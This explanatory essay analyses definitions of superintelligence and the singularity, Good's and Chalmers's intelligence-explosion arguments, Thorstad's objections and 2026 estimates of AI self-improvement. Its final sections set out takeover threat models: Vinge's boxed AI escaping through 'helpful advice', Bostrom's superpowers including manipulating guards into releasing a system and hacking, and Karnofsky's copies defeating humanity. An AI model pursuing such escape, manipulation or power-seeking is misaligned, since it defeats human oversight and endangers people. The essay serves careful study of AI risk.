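# Must an AI be superintelligent to be dangerous? The disputed thresholds of superintelligence and the singularity

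## What superintelligence, singularity and calibration mean

Superintelligence usually means an intellect far more capable than a human one, and most people who use the word are thinking of a machine. The technological singularity, or "the singularity", is a supposed turning point in the history of technology that many accounts tie to the arrival of such machines. Both terms come up constantly in arguments about whether people could lose control of artificial intelligence (AI). People often treat them as a threshold beyond which AI is no longer just one more technology with its own hazards, because humans might lose the ability to decide their own future. Writers on AI risk call that outcome disempowerment. How close the threshold looks depends a good deal on the definition, and people who argue about it often use different definitions.

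The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* tentatively describes it as an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Erler and Müller 2025, *AI as IA*). Bostrom left open how it would be built and whether it would be conscious.

Shorter definitions are common. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, defines the word as "greater-than-human intelligence". Read literally, that includes a pocket calculator, which is better at arithmetic than any living person. *Superintelligence is coming soon*, an AI Myths web page critical of the whole idea, makes this objection and adds that by similar reasoning a drug-sniffing dog is superintelligent too. Torres clearly meant something broader, since the article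 describes the system acting through laboratory equipment, nuclear warning systems and the global economy. But that breadth appears only in the examples, and "exceeds humans" alone doesn't distinguish a machine that could change the world from a calculator.

### Four choices inside every definition

A definition of superintelligence has to specify how many domains count, or a calculator could qualify. It also has to specify whom the system must beat, by how much, and how much time, how many copies and which tools each side gets. If it omits any of these, readers have to fill in the gap themselves, which is a more serious problem in a law than in an essay.

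Bostrom's definitions differ on whom a superintelligence must surpass. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) required an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", while the 2014 definition mentions only "humans". Another wording in the 2014 book returns to "the best current human minds" but requires superiority in "many very general cognitive domains", not virtually all of them. Wilks (2019) notes that Bostrom concedes this wording is vague. A machine can surpass most people years before it surpasses the best. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that chess programs already played better than almost all humans, but the computer Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997.

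Comparing an AI with organisations instead of individuals sets a much higher threshold for superintelligence. Bostrom (1998) denied that companies or the scientific community were superintelligences, partly because nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, requires a superintelligence to outperform large groups of human experts at virtually everything. Under its definition, artificial general intelligence (AGI) need only match the median person on most cognitive tasks.

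Superintelligence is broader than what Bostrom calls "domain-specific" superintelligence, which describes narrow superhuman systems. Erler and Müller's examples of these are Deep Blue and AlphaZero, a Google program for Go, chess and shogi. Between the two are systems with uneven abilities, often called "jagged", which are far above humans at some tasks and below them at others. Genewein and colleagues expect even the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the checklist approach altogether, arguing that the list of possible skills is endless and that what matters is how fast a system adapts to a new one. That is a fair criticism of testing, but the paper's own definition requires a system that can adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do", which again raises the question of which humans.

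Words like "greatly" and "much" don't specify how large the AI's lead must be. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes a numerical test. For each family of tasks, the tester subtracts the average quality score of a team of human experts from the AI's, then divides by the standard error of that difference. The AI clears the family if the result meets a threshold, such as 2. To count as superintelligent, it must clear every family and show accelerating self-improvement, among other conditions. This formula measures how sure the tester can be that the AI leads, but it is a poor measure of how large the lead is. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so with enough tasks an AI can pass with a lead so small that few people would say it "greatly exceeds" the experts. If the task-by-task differences have a standard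 deviation of 10 points, a lead of 2 points is enough on 100 tasks, and a lead of 0.2 points is enough on 10,000.

Whether an AI counts as superintelligent can depend on the time, copies and tools allowed in the comparison with humans. Genewein and colleagues compare the AI with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and they want the AI to finish perhaps ten times faster. Without some such limit on tools, the humans could first build a superintelligence and then have it do the task. The AI may run as millions of instances at once. In a separate essay, Bostrom counts easy copying among the advantages of machines, since each copy can start with everything its predecessors learned, and he lists raw speed first as the most obvious advantage. Vinge made a separate grade, "weak superhumanity", for a mind of human quality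 that runs much faster. But he thought speed had limits, since a thousand years of dog life, run at high speed, would probably not add up to any human insight.

All these definitions set an absolute threshold, a level of ability that doesn't depend on the system's opponents. They use humans only as a standard of comparison. Genewein and colleagues admit that this standard shifts, because people with better technology can do more, so fixing a date helps here as well. A relative threshold depends on specific opponents, such as the people who built the system or those who would try to stop it, and it can be far lower. A burglar doesn't need to be cleverer than humanity at large, only good enough with locks to get into one particular house.

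### What people mean by the singularity

Superintelligence is a level of ability. The singularity is an event or a process, and the disagreement is over what kind.

Histories of the word "singularity" usually start with *John von Neumann*, a memorial article by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalls a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. The wording is Ulam's. He puts another of von Neumann's remarks in quotation marks just before this passage, but he paraphrases this one. Nothing in the passage concerns thinking machines.

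Vinge thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He described it as the point where prediction fails and "our models must be discarded" because minds greater than human ones are driving events. He listed AI as one of several routes to that point, along with computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

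The inventor Ray Kurzweil, author of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), expects accelerating change to lead to the singularity. According to AI Myths, he expects human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, when people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. Another idea is the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems and each step makes the next one faster or larger. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for it in the 1960s.

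Yudkowsky (2007) divides singularity thought into three major schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change | Change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new inventions fairly precisely |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than human ones will produce a future different in kind | Nobody less intelligent than those minds can predict anything about that future |
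| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and ability surges to superintelligence |

Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support each other but the strong ones contradict each other. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will be like. That prediction would contradict both the strong event horizon claim, that no such forecast is possible, and the strong intelligence explosion claim, that progress will have outpaced the old curve. Yudkowsky lists himself as an advocate of the intelligence explosion, but the contradiction holds whichever side one takes. His claim that Vinge coined the word "singularity" is weaker,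 because Vinge's own paper reprints Ulam's earlier use of it.

Each of the weaker versions can also be true without the others. Human engineers might keep technology growing exponentially for a century without any machine ever designing another. A single superhuman machine that never improved itself could be very hard to predict, even if nothing else in the world was changing quickly. Some firm predictions would still be possible, though. A club player facing Deep Blue has no idea where it will move next but can safely predict who will win. This is a real problem for the strong event horizon claim, and it matters for risk because the result of a contest is what people most want to predict.

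Genewein and colleagues distinguish exponential growth, which never reaches infinity on any date, however fast it is, from hyperbolic growth, which does because the growth rate rises with the thing that is growing. If the first doubling takes a year, the next six months, the next three, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Only hyperbolic growth contains an actual singularity, and they note that in finite systems frictions typically slow it down long before that point. They also accept that people now use "singularity" for rapid AI progress generally, which is relevant to the 2026 announcements that the singularity has arrived. None of these meanings specifies a level of ability at which a system becomes dangerous.

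### Calibration

Calibration is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. Suppose a system gives 100 answers with 90% confidence in each. If 90 are right, it is perfectly calibrated on those answers. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Calibration is separate from how much the system knows, because if it had given those same 100 answers with 60% confidence, it would have been perfectly calibrated and still wrong 40 times.

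A system that misjudges its own chances of success probably falls short of superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, since estimating probabilities is surely one of the domains of interest. It may still be dangerous. Overconfidence would hinder a system that gets only one attempt at something difficult and has to know when the odds are good enough. It would matter much less where the system can fail without consequence and try again, as when it searches its own copy of a piece of software for flaws.

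### The central claim

The absolute definitions call into question the claim that, to cause a given harm, a system need only exceed its builders and overseers in the abilities relevant to that harm.

This specifies the same four things differently. The system has to outperform its builders and overseers only in the domains the harm requires, and only by enough to get past them. The comparison gives each side the time, copies and tools it actually has. The system can be poor at everything else, including calibration, as long as the harm doesn't depend on it.

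Vinge argued against keeping a fast AI locked up by asking the reader to imagine being shut in a house, with limited contact with masters who think a million times more slowly. One day for them is about 2,700 years for the prisoner, who Vinge thought would sooner or later come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. The prisoner has an ordinary human mind, but he thinks much faster than his masters, and that is the advantage that matters for escaping. This is only a thought experiment, and it assumes that the masters listen to advice.

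The claim is about ability, so it doesn't predict that a capable system will do harm. To do harm, the system would also need access to the means, and either a harmful goal or a person directing it to cause harm. The claim also doesn't imply that weaker systems are safe, since careless overseers can be harmed by much less capable ones. It has to be applied to each kind of harm separately, because different harms require different skills. A calculator is better than its makers at arithmetic, but hardly any harm requires only arithmetic, and a system with every skill needed to break into a computer network may have few of the skills needed to disempower a country.

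Several things would make the claim false. Grave harms might require nearly every ability, which would put the relative threshold about where Bostrom's is. Builders and overseers might be the wrong people to compare with, because police, rival companies, governments or other AI systems could step in with skills the builders lacked. Or the obstacle might be one that an AI couldn't overcome by being more capable than its overseers, such as a scarce material or a physical process that takes years.

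Someone could also defend the claim unfairly by calling any weakness that made the system fail "relevant" after the event. To prevent this, one has to list the relevant abilities before looking at the outcome. The clearest counterexample would then be a system that outperformed its builders and overseers at everything on the list, had the access it needed, made the attempt, and still failed because it was bad at something that was not on the list.

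## I. J. Good's argument from machines that design better machines

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which many later writers date to 1965, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design even better machines. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything again, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Many quotations of the passage omit this proviso. The article opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

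Good defined his machine about as broadly as Bostrom later defined superintelligence, but his argument depends only on its skill at designing machines. The argument would still work for a machine that couldn't follow a joke or cross-examine a witness, as long as it was better at design than the people who designed it. A few years earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had required only a machine "good enough" for people to put it to work on a better one. He already expected an explosion from that point, leading to utopia or human extermination, depending on how the machines handled it.

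So the threshold in Good's argument is relative, and a machine crosses it by becoming better than its designers at designing machines. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explains why this matters. People designed this machine, so it is within the range of what people can design. A better designer can design machines beyond that range, and can therefore design one better than itself.

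That inference is sound only if the machine is compared with whoever actually designs such machines. Good compared it with individuals, but designing a modern AI system takes a company with a large staff and a great deal of computing power. A machine could be a better designer than any engineer there and still be worse than all of them working together with their tools. It might also surpass them only by being faster or cheaper, in which case the first machine it designs could be no better than itself.

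Good's inference requires only that machines excel at designing machines, but his conclusion depends on broader abilities. If machines kept getting better at designing machines and at nothing else, human intelligence would be far behind in that one activity, but people would still have to invent their own vaccines. The conclusion that the machine is "the last invention" therefore assumes that design ability would bring the other abilities with it, and Good gives no argument that it would. He also moves from what the machine *could* design to what *would* happen, which assumes that somebody lets it try and that it does try.

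### Chalmers's version

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that critics could say exactly which step they reject. He distinguishes three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. AI++ is what he means by superintelligence, and it is a good deal more demanding than Bostrom's "greatly exceeds". The argument then has three premises:

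1. There will be AI, within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

David Chalmers was more cautious about dates than Good, who had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

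The case for the second premise rests on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to get more intelligent ones. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a human brain in software isn't clearly extendible either, because past a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning looks much more promising, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Someone who rejects the premise would have to say that human intelligence is at or near a maximum, or that we can create minds as intelligent as our own but no more so, and Chalmers finds neither very plausible.

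The third premise is Good's argument again, and Chalmers names the assumption it depends on. The *proportionality thesis* holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is true and the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its makers, that AI+ can make a system at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on up to AI++. Chalmers says the thesis need only hold for one type of system and for as many steps as it takes to reach AI++, perhaps 100.

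All three premises carry the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples include disasters, resource shortages, lack of interest and active prevention. Chalmers excludes the broader definition of a defeater as whatever prevents a singularity, because it would make the argument nearly trivial. He thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning that people or machines would choose not to take the next step, but he wasn't confident that governments would make that choice. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, the consensus was that the US government wouldn't block the research, because a foreign power might then succeed first.

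Chalmers also gave a version that drops the word "intelligence", and it fits the relative threshold better. It requires a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, so that systems with more of it can make systems with proportionately more again. It also requires that this capacity correlate with something people care about, such as the ability to do science, make weapons or take over the world. If programming ability explodes and the correlation holds, the other ability explodes too. The process could in principle start from a system far below human level overall, provided that it could improve itself or design better successors. Chalmers doubted that such a system was likely, and the clearest case he could find of something able to amplify intelligence was humans.

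He admits that it is an open question whether abilities that go together in people also go together in machines. A machine's capacity for calculation might increase greatly without much gain in wisdom.

### Why beating the designer is not enough

The proportionality thesis can fail even if every machine is more intelligent than its designer. In Chalmers's example, a 10% gain might lead to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The table compares that series with a constant 10% gain and with gains that shrink more slowly (10%, then a half, a third and a quarter of 10%, and so on). The first designers' intelligence is set at 1.

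| Generations | Constant gain of 10% | Gain halves each time | Gain falls to a half, a third, a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.21 | 1.56 |
| Limit | none | about 1.21 | none |

With halving gains, each machine is better than the one that built it, but none exceeds about 1.21 times the original designers' ability. Good's premise holds at every step, but there is no explosion. With the slowly shrinking gains, ability has no upper limit but takes about 620 generations to double, so the lack of a limit doesn't guarantee rapid growth either.

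The table also leaves out time. At a constant gain of 10% per generation, a hundredfold improvement takes 49 generations. That is less than a year if each generation takes a week, but about half a century if each takes a year, which would give people plenty of time to notice and react. Chalmers gets a singularity in the strict mathematical sense only by assuming that each generation is twice as fast as the last, as well as 10% more intelligent.

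Economists account for gains and time together by measuring the return to research, which is the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of the research effort behind it. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, that each doubling of their efficiency doubles the effort they can supply, and that doubling the effort at a given moment doubles the progress.

With a return of 2, each doubling needs only about 1.4 times the effort of the last to finish in the same time. The machines supply twice the effort, so it takes about 70% as long. If the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many fit into about three and a half years. With a return of one half, each doubling needs four times the effort to keep the same pace, but the machines supply only twice, so it takes twice as long as the last. With a return of exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential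 growth. A constant 10% gain per generation also produces exponential growth if all generations are equally long.

In this model, a low return only makes progress slower and slower. Progress levels off, as the halving series does, only if returns fall steeply as the work goes on or the technology reaches a ceiling.

Real AI research still depends on people and on computing power, so AI ability doesn't turn into research effort one for one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, allow for this by multiplying three quantities:

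- the return to research, as above, where the technology is algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level);
- how much research effort rises when AI ability rises;
- how much AI ability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises.

If the product is above 1, progress speeds up even with no extra people or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. If it is below 1, the loop still helps but cannot sustain acceleration on its own. They cite Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow as an example of the mistake this corrects, since it may not follow if ideas become harder to find or the loop hits a bottleneck. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for a much stronger outcome, in which AI ability reaches infinity in finite time.

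### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that defenders of the hypothesis haven't given good reason to expect the gains from self-improvement to be sustained. The hypothesis is that the general intelligence of self-improving systems will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude beyond humans. Thorstad is willing to grant that AI may come close to human intelligence, but he disputes the predicted growth after that.

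Thorstad begins by arguing that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim and needs correspondingly strong evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Fast growth is common, but it usually doesn't last. A well-known model from 1960 extrapolated the growth of the world's population to infinity by 2026. Thorstad cites a projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

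Thorstad thinks Chalmers's evidence is far too thin to support the proportionality thesis. Chalmers pointed out that the computing pioneer Alan Turing designed a computer while an average person designed nothing of importance, even though he took Turing's design ability to be only somewhat greater. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. He also objects that it confuses intelligence with design ability, because some of Turing's contemporaries were surely more intelligent than Turing but far worse at designing computers. Both criticisms seem right, but the second does little harm to the version about programming ability and supports the idea that design ability is what should be measured.

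Thorstad's most substantial objection is that ideas get harder to find, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than 40 drugs that US regulators approved, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in computer chips fell eighteenfold, so the industry needed far more labour and capital to keep up with Moore's law. Thorstad argues that machines would face the same difficulty, because it lies in the problem and not in whoever is working on it.

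That is probably true, but a self-improving AI also supplies more effort as it improves, so what matters is how fast the difficulty rises compared with the effort. Thorstad's chip figures allow a rough estimate. Chip capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, or about 21 times, while research effort rose eighteenfold, which is about four doublings. That is a return to research of about 5, far above 1. If each doubling of chip capacity had also doubled the effort going into chip research, growth in capacity would have accelerated out of control decades ago, even with falling research productivity.

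The same figures weaken Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom, who treats the rate at which intelligence grows as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that each further unit of improvement takes. To show that recalcitrance could fall, Bostrom supposed that something like Moore's law had come from a roughly constant effort. Thorstad points out that the effort grew eighteenfold. But capacity grew about two- or threemillionfold over the same period, so each added unit of capacity still took far less effort.

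Chip research didn't become a runaway process because more transistors don't translate directly into more research. Thorstad's argument is stronger on this point. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The best circuits of 2022 had about 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

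Whether a gain is linear or exponential depends on the scale, however. In chess and Go, players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. If a program's rating rises linearly, its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Chalmers had already noted that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how much research comes out at the end of the loop. Changing the scale for AI ability changes two of their three quantities in opposite directions, so the product stays the same. The useful question is therefore how much faster AI research goes when the AI gets better, and studying it doesn't require first settling what intelligence is.

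Bottlenecks and physical limits are harder to answer. If nine tenths of a job becomes instantaneous and the last tenth doesn't change, the job gets only ten times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Better hardware needs mines, factories and power stations, which are unlikely to all become thousands of times faster overnight. Chalmers accepts that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources. But he replies that known energy sources would probably last for many generations of AI+, and that even a modest gain in intelligence would have some of the same effects if it came with a large gain in speed. That might be enough for a very big change, but it doesn't support Bostrom's figure of 18 months.

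Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that takes us only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what we know now. They become a serious obstacle when improvement has to continue over many orders of magnitude. This concession matters a lot for the relative threshold, because his objections could all be correct and machines could still outdo their builders at building machines. Even the halving series ends with a designer 21% better than the original ones. What such systems could do to people without any further self-improvement is a separate argument, and Thorstad thinks its defenders have a lot more work to do.

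### Haven't tools always made better tools?

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding argues that machines designing machines would not be very new. Engineers have always used the best existing tools to build the next ones, and some of those tools have been superhuman for decades at tasks such as calculation. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, whose example is the chip maker Intel. Intel's engineers design new chips on computers that contain Intel chips, so better chips help to produce better chips. Despite this loop, Intel's growth slowed as the company got larger.

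Such loops exist, and Cunningham and colleagues say that arguably most technologies have them. The issue is how strong the loop is, and in Intel's case people were still doing much of the work. Amdahl's law shows why that matters. If tools do half the work, even infinitely good tools can only double the speed. If they do 90% of it, the limit is a tenfold speedup, and at 99% it is a hundredfold. The limit disappears only when tools do all the work. The long history of tools that left part of the work to people is therefore weak evidence about a tool that does all of it.

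Vinding replies that even with a million times as many agents writing software, hardware production and energy would soon limit progress, and speeding those up means speeding up the whole economy. That seems fair, but revenue from more capable AI could pay for some of the hardware. Cunningham and colleagues include a loop in which better AI earns more money, which buys more chips, which produce better AI. They expect these larger economic loops to be slower than loops that run through algorithms alone.

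### How much AI contributes to AI research in 2026

By 2026 the loop was no longer hypothetical. In June the AI company Anthropic said that its Claude models were writing most of its code, 80% of it according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Cunningham and colleagues, citing Favaro and Clark, report that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

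Neither number means that research goes eight times faster. Human review limited the speedup almost at once, as Amdahl's law would predict, because people still had to check the code and couldn't keep up. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers three futures. In the first, the trend stalls. In the second, AI makes staff vastly more productive while people keep choosing the direction. In the third, AI improves itself without them. Anthropic places itself in the second, and thinks a stall is unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. It has an obvious interest in that forecast, and many S-shaped curves show no flattening until fairly late.

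Estimates of AI's effect on people's productivity vary widely. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, surveyed technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic estimated a gain of roughly four times in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document of test results it published with that model. Cunningham and colleagues find the size of these numbers hard to interpret, though not their upward direction, and would prefer a randomised trial.

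If the threshold is designing AI better than its human designers do, AI systems have passed it for some parts of the job but not others. According to the system cards for Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Cunningham and colleagues review, models generally beat people at optimisation problems even when the people have 8 to 40 hours to work on them. The same models have low pass rates on complex debugging problems. Expert raters have judged AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, but another team found weaknesses both in choosing what to work on and in carrying it out. Building a new model takes all of these skills, so on this evidence the company that built the AI is still the better designer overall.

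*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that headline figures for growing AI participation in research don't by themselves show sustained self-improvement, which requires the improvements from one cycle to raise the capacity for making further ones. It also points out that a whole laboratory of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers can improve itself in this sense, without any single program rewriting its own code.

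Cunningham and colleagues try to quantify the loop. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from benchmark results. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which gives a return to research of 1. Tripling efficiency raises the index by about seven points. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort in turn, so each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%, continuously compounded. From AI engineers' reports, they estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, seven points don't quite double research effort, so the loop isn't self-sustaining. They add that the figure has been rising lately, and they don't rule out that it will reach the threshold in the near future.

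They call this a very rough calculation, and its result can change with the estimate of algorithmic progress. One of the other estimates they list is tenfold a year, and it covers the whole training process, whereas theirs covers only the initial stage. Using that estimate and changing nothing else gives a return to research of about 2.1 and lowers the line to about 7% per point, so 9% is above it. A third estimate, also for the whole process, is 3.5-fold a year. It puts the line between 13% and 14%, so 9% is below it, as in the original calculation.

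The other input, the growth of research effort, could be wrong in the opposite direction. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that research effort is growing faster than it used to. If it grew fivefold a year while efficiency still only tripled, the line would be above 20%. AI companies could make this estimate more precise by publishing what they spend on running AI for their own research, but Cunningham and colleagues found no data on that spending.

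Even if the loop crosses the line, it is an open question which abilities would accelerate, and this is the gap in Good's conclusion. In their 2026 model, Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow ability to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ability feeds back into the loop. It could plausibly improve rapidly along with mathematics and much of coding, where answers are easy to check, while a shortage of data held back practical work that is harder to check. An AI company might then have a system that is better at designing AI than its entire research staff, and improves every month, but is no better than its predecessor at running a hospital.

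## The argument that an AI need only outmatch those who would stop it

Harming a hospital takes fewer skills than running one. An AI that was brilliant with software and poor at everything else might still shut down a hospital's computers if it could get past whoever was guarding them. Several writers have built arguments about human disempowerment on this idea. They agree that the danger could start below general superintelligence, but they give quite different reasons and differ on which opponents the AI would have to outmatch.

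### Bostrom's six superpowers

In the sixth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether a machine that wanted control of the world could get it. He didn't think a general measure of intelligence would help to answer this. If we somehow learned that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do, and it might be little more than a bundle of tricks for solving test questions. So he listed six strategically important tasks, and said that a system has a "superpower" if it is good enough at one of them:

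- *intelligence amplification*, or making itself and other systems more intelligent;
- *strategizing*, which includes forecasting, planning for distant goals and overcoming intelligent opponents;
- *social manipulation*, which could win human helpers or persuade the people guarding the system to release it;
- *hacking*, which could bring in money, computing power and control of machinery;
- *technology research*, which could produce weapons or means of surveillance;
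- *economic productivity*, which earns money to buy influence and hardware.

A full superintelligence would have all six, but Bostrom argued that a system could start with one and use it to get the others. The obvious candidate is intelligence amplification, the self-improvement loop Good described. Strategizing might also work, since a good enough strategist could get human researchers to choose it as the system to improve.

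However, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Being a better hacker than any human wouldn't qualify. The system would have to be better than all the world's security companies, intelligence agencies and defensive software put together. This relative threshold is extremely high, and Bostrom relaxes only the number of domains in which a system must meet it.

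He wasn't sure how far he could relax even that requirement. Building a machine with any one of the six superpowers seemed to him "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI in general. He could imagine a specialised engineering AI with only the technology superpower, but he suspected it would also need to interpret what users wanted, predict how its designs would behave in the real world and obtain materials. He left open whether a system could keep some of the superpowers for long without acquiring the rest.

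One of his own illustrations, a takeover story borrowed from Yudkowsky, suggests a more uneven system that is superhuman at one thing and about as good as a person at several others. Only the technical breakthrough in the story takes more than human ability. Swindlers find gullible strangers and talk them into helping every day, and a human thought up the AI's whole plan.

Bostrom's claim that one superpower can lead to the rest also depends on how much opposition a system faces. He argued that if nobody opposes a system, its level of ability hardly matters above a certain minimum, because it has time to acquire whatever it lacks. A system meets his minimum if it could eventually settle and rebuild a large part of the reachable universe, assuming it is patient, careful about threats to its own survival and has no rivals. According to the reading guide, human intelligence is probably enough.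 Yet no human government is close to controlling even this planet, because other governments oppose it. Similar minds could therefore be close to powerless or close to all-powerful, depending on the opposition they face.

### Karnofsky's copies

Even without a superpower, AI systems might win through their numbers. Holden Karnofsky made this argument in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog, Cold Takes. By "defeat" he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He assumes that each AI has roughly the abilities of a skilled person working remotely from a computer.

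The estimate is based on how much more computation it takes to train such a system than to run it. Karnofsky took his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which uses the human brain to estimate how much computing power advanced AI will need. He assumed that training the first human-level system, around 2036, would take 10³⁰ computing operations, and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computation used for training would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could use the same amount of computation to run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

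Both inputs are very uncertain, and a change in either changes the number of copies by the same factor. If a copy takes ten times as much computation to run, the number falls to about 30 million. If training takes only a thousandth as much computation and running a copy takes the same amount as before, it falls to about 300,000, no more than the population of a city. Karnofsky says the report's central assumptions would give a larger number than his. But AI companies now get part of their models' ability by letting them reason for longer about each problem, which increases the computation needed for each unit of work.

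A population of three hundred million wouldn't automatically control the world, since several countries are about that size, but Karnofsky treats the number as a starting point. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more cheaply, until there were billions of them. They might also be as productive as unusually well-paid scientists and engineers. He asks readers to imagine a rapidly growing population of highly skilled humans, comparable in size to our own, on another planet and trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Most people would find that alarming even if none of those humans was a genius.

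But the growth is also the least supported part of the argument. Copies can write software as fast as the hardware allows, but factories and laboratory experiments are limited by the speed of physical processes, and the AIs would have to build up their resources before anyone stopped them. Copies of a single system may also share its mistakes, so a hundred million of them could all misjudge the same thing.

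Karnofsky presents this as a way to lose "without 'superintelligence'". His argument shows that no individual copy has to be superhuman, but the group that defeats humanity might still count as a superintelligence. Bostrom allowed for *collective* superintelligence, which a large enough number of human-like minds might form, and Genewein and colleagues compare the superintelligence they describe with tens of thousands of coordinated experts. Hundreds of millions of coordinated copies could well meet that standard.

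### Carlsmith's lower bar, and a higher one

The threshold in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) requires much less breadth than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and a much smaller lead than Bostrom's superpowers. Carlsmith says a system has "advanced capability" if it outperforms the best humans at a group of tasks that give a lot of real-world power to whoever does them very well, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. Many smaller systems working together can qualify, but they should be able to do the tasks almost entirely without people. Carlsmith explicitly says that this requires neither AGI nor superintelligence.

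Carlsmith admits that an AI could meet this definition and still be unable to take over anything. He deliberately chose a low threshold to avoid leaving out systems that might be dangerous, even though it would include some that aren't very threatening. He had never come across a good capability threshold that was both necessary and sufficient for the risk, and he doubted that one exists.

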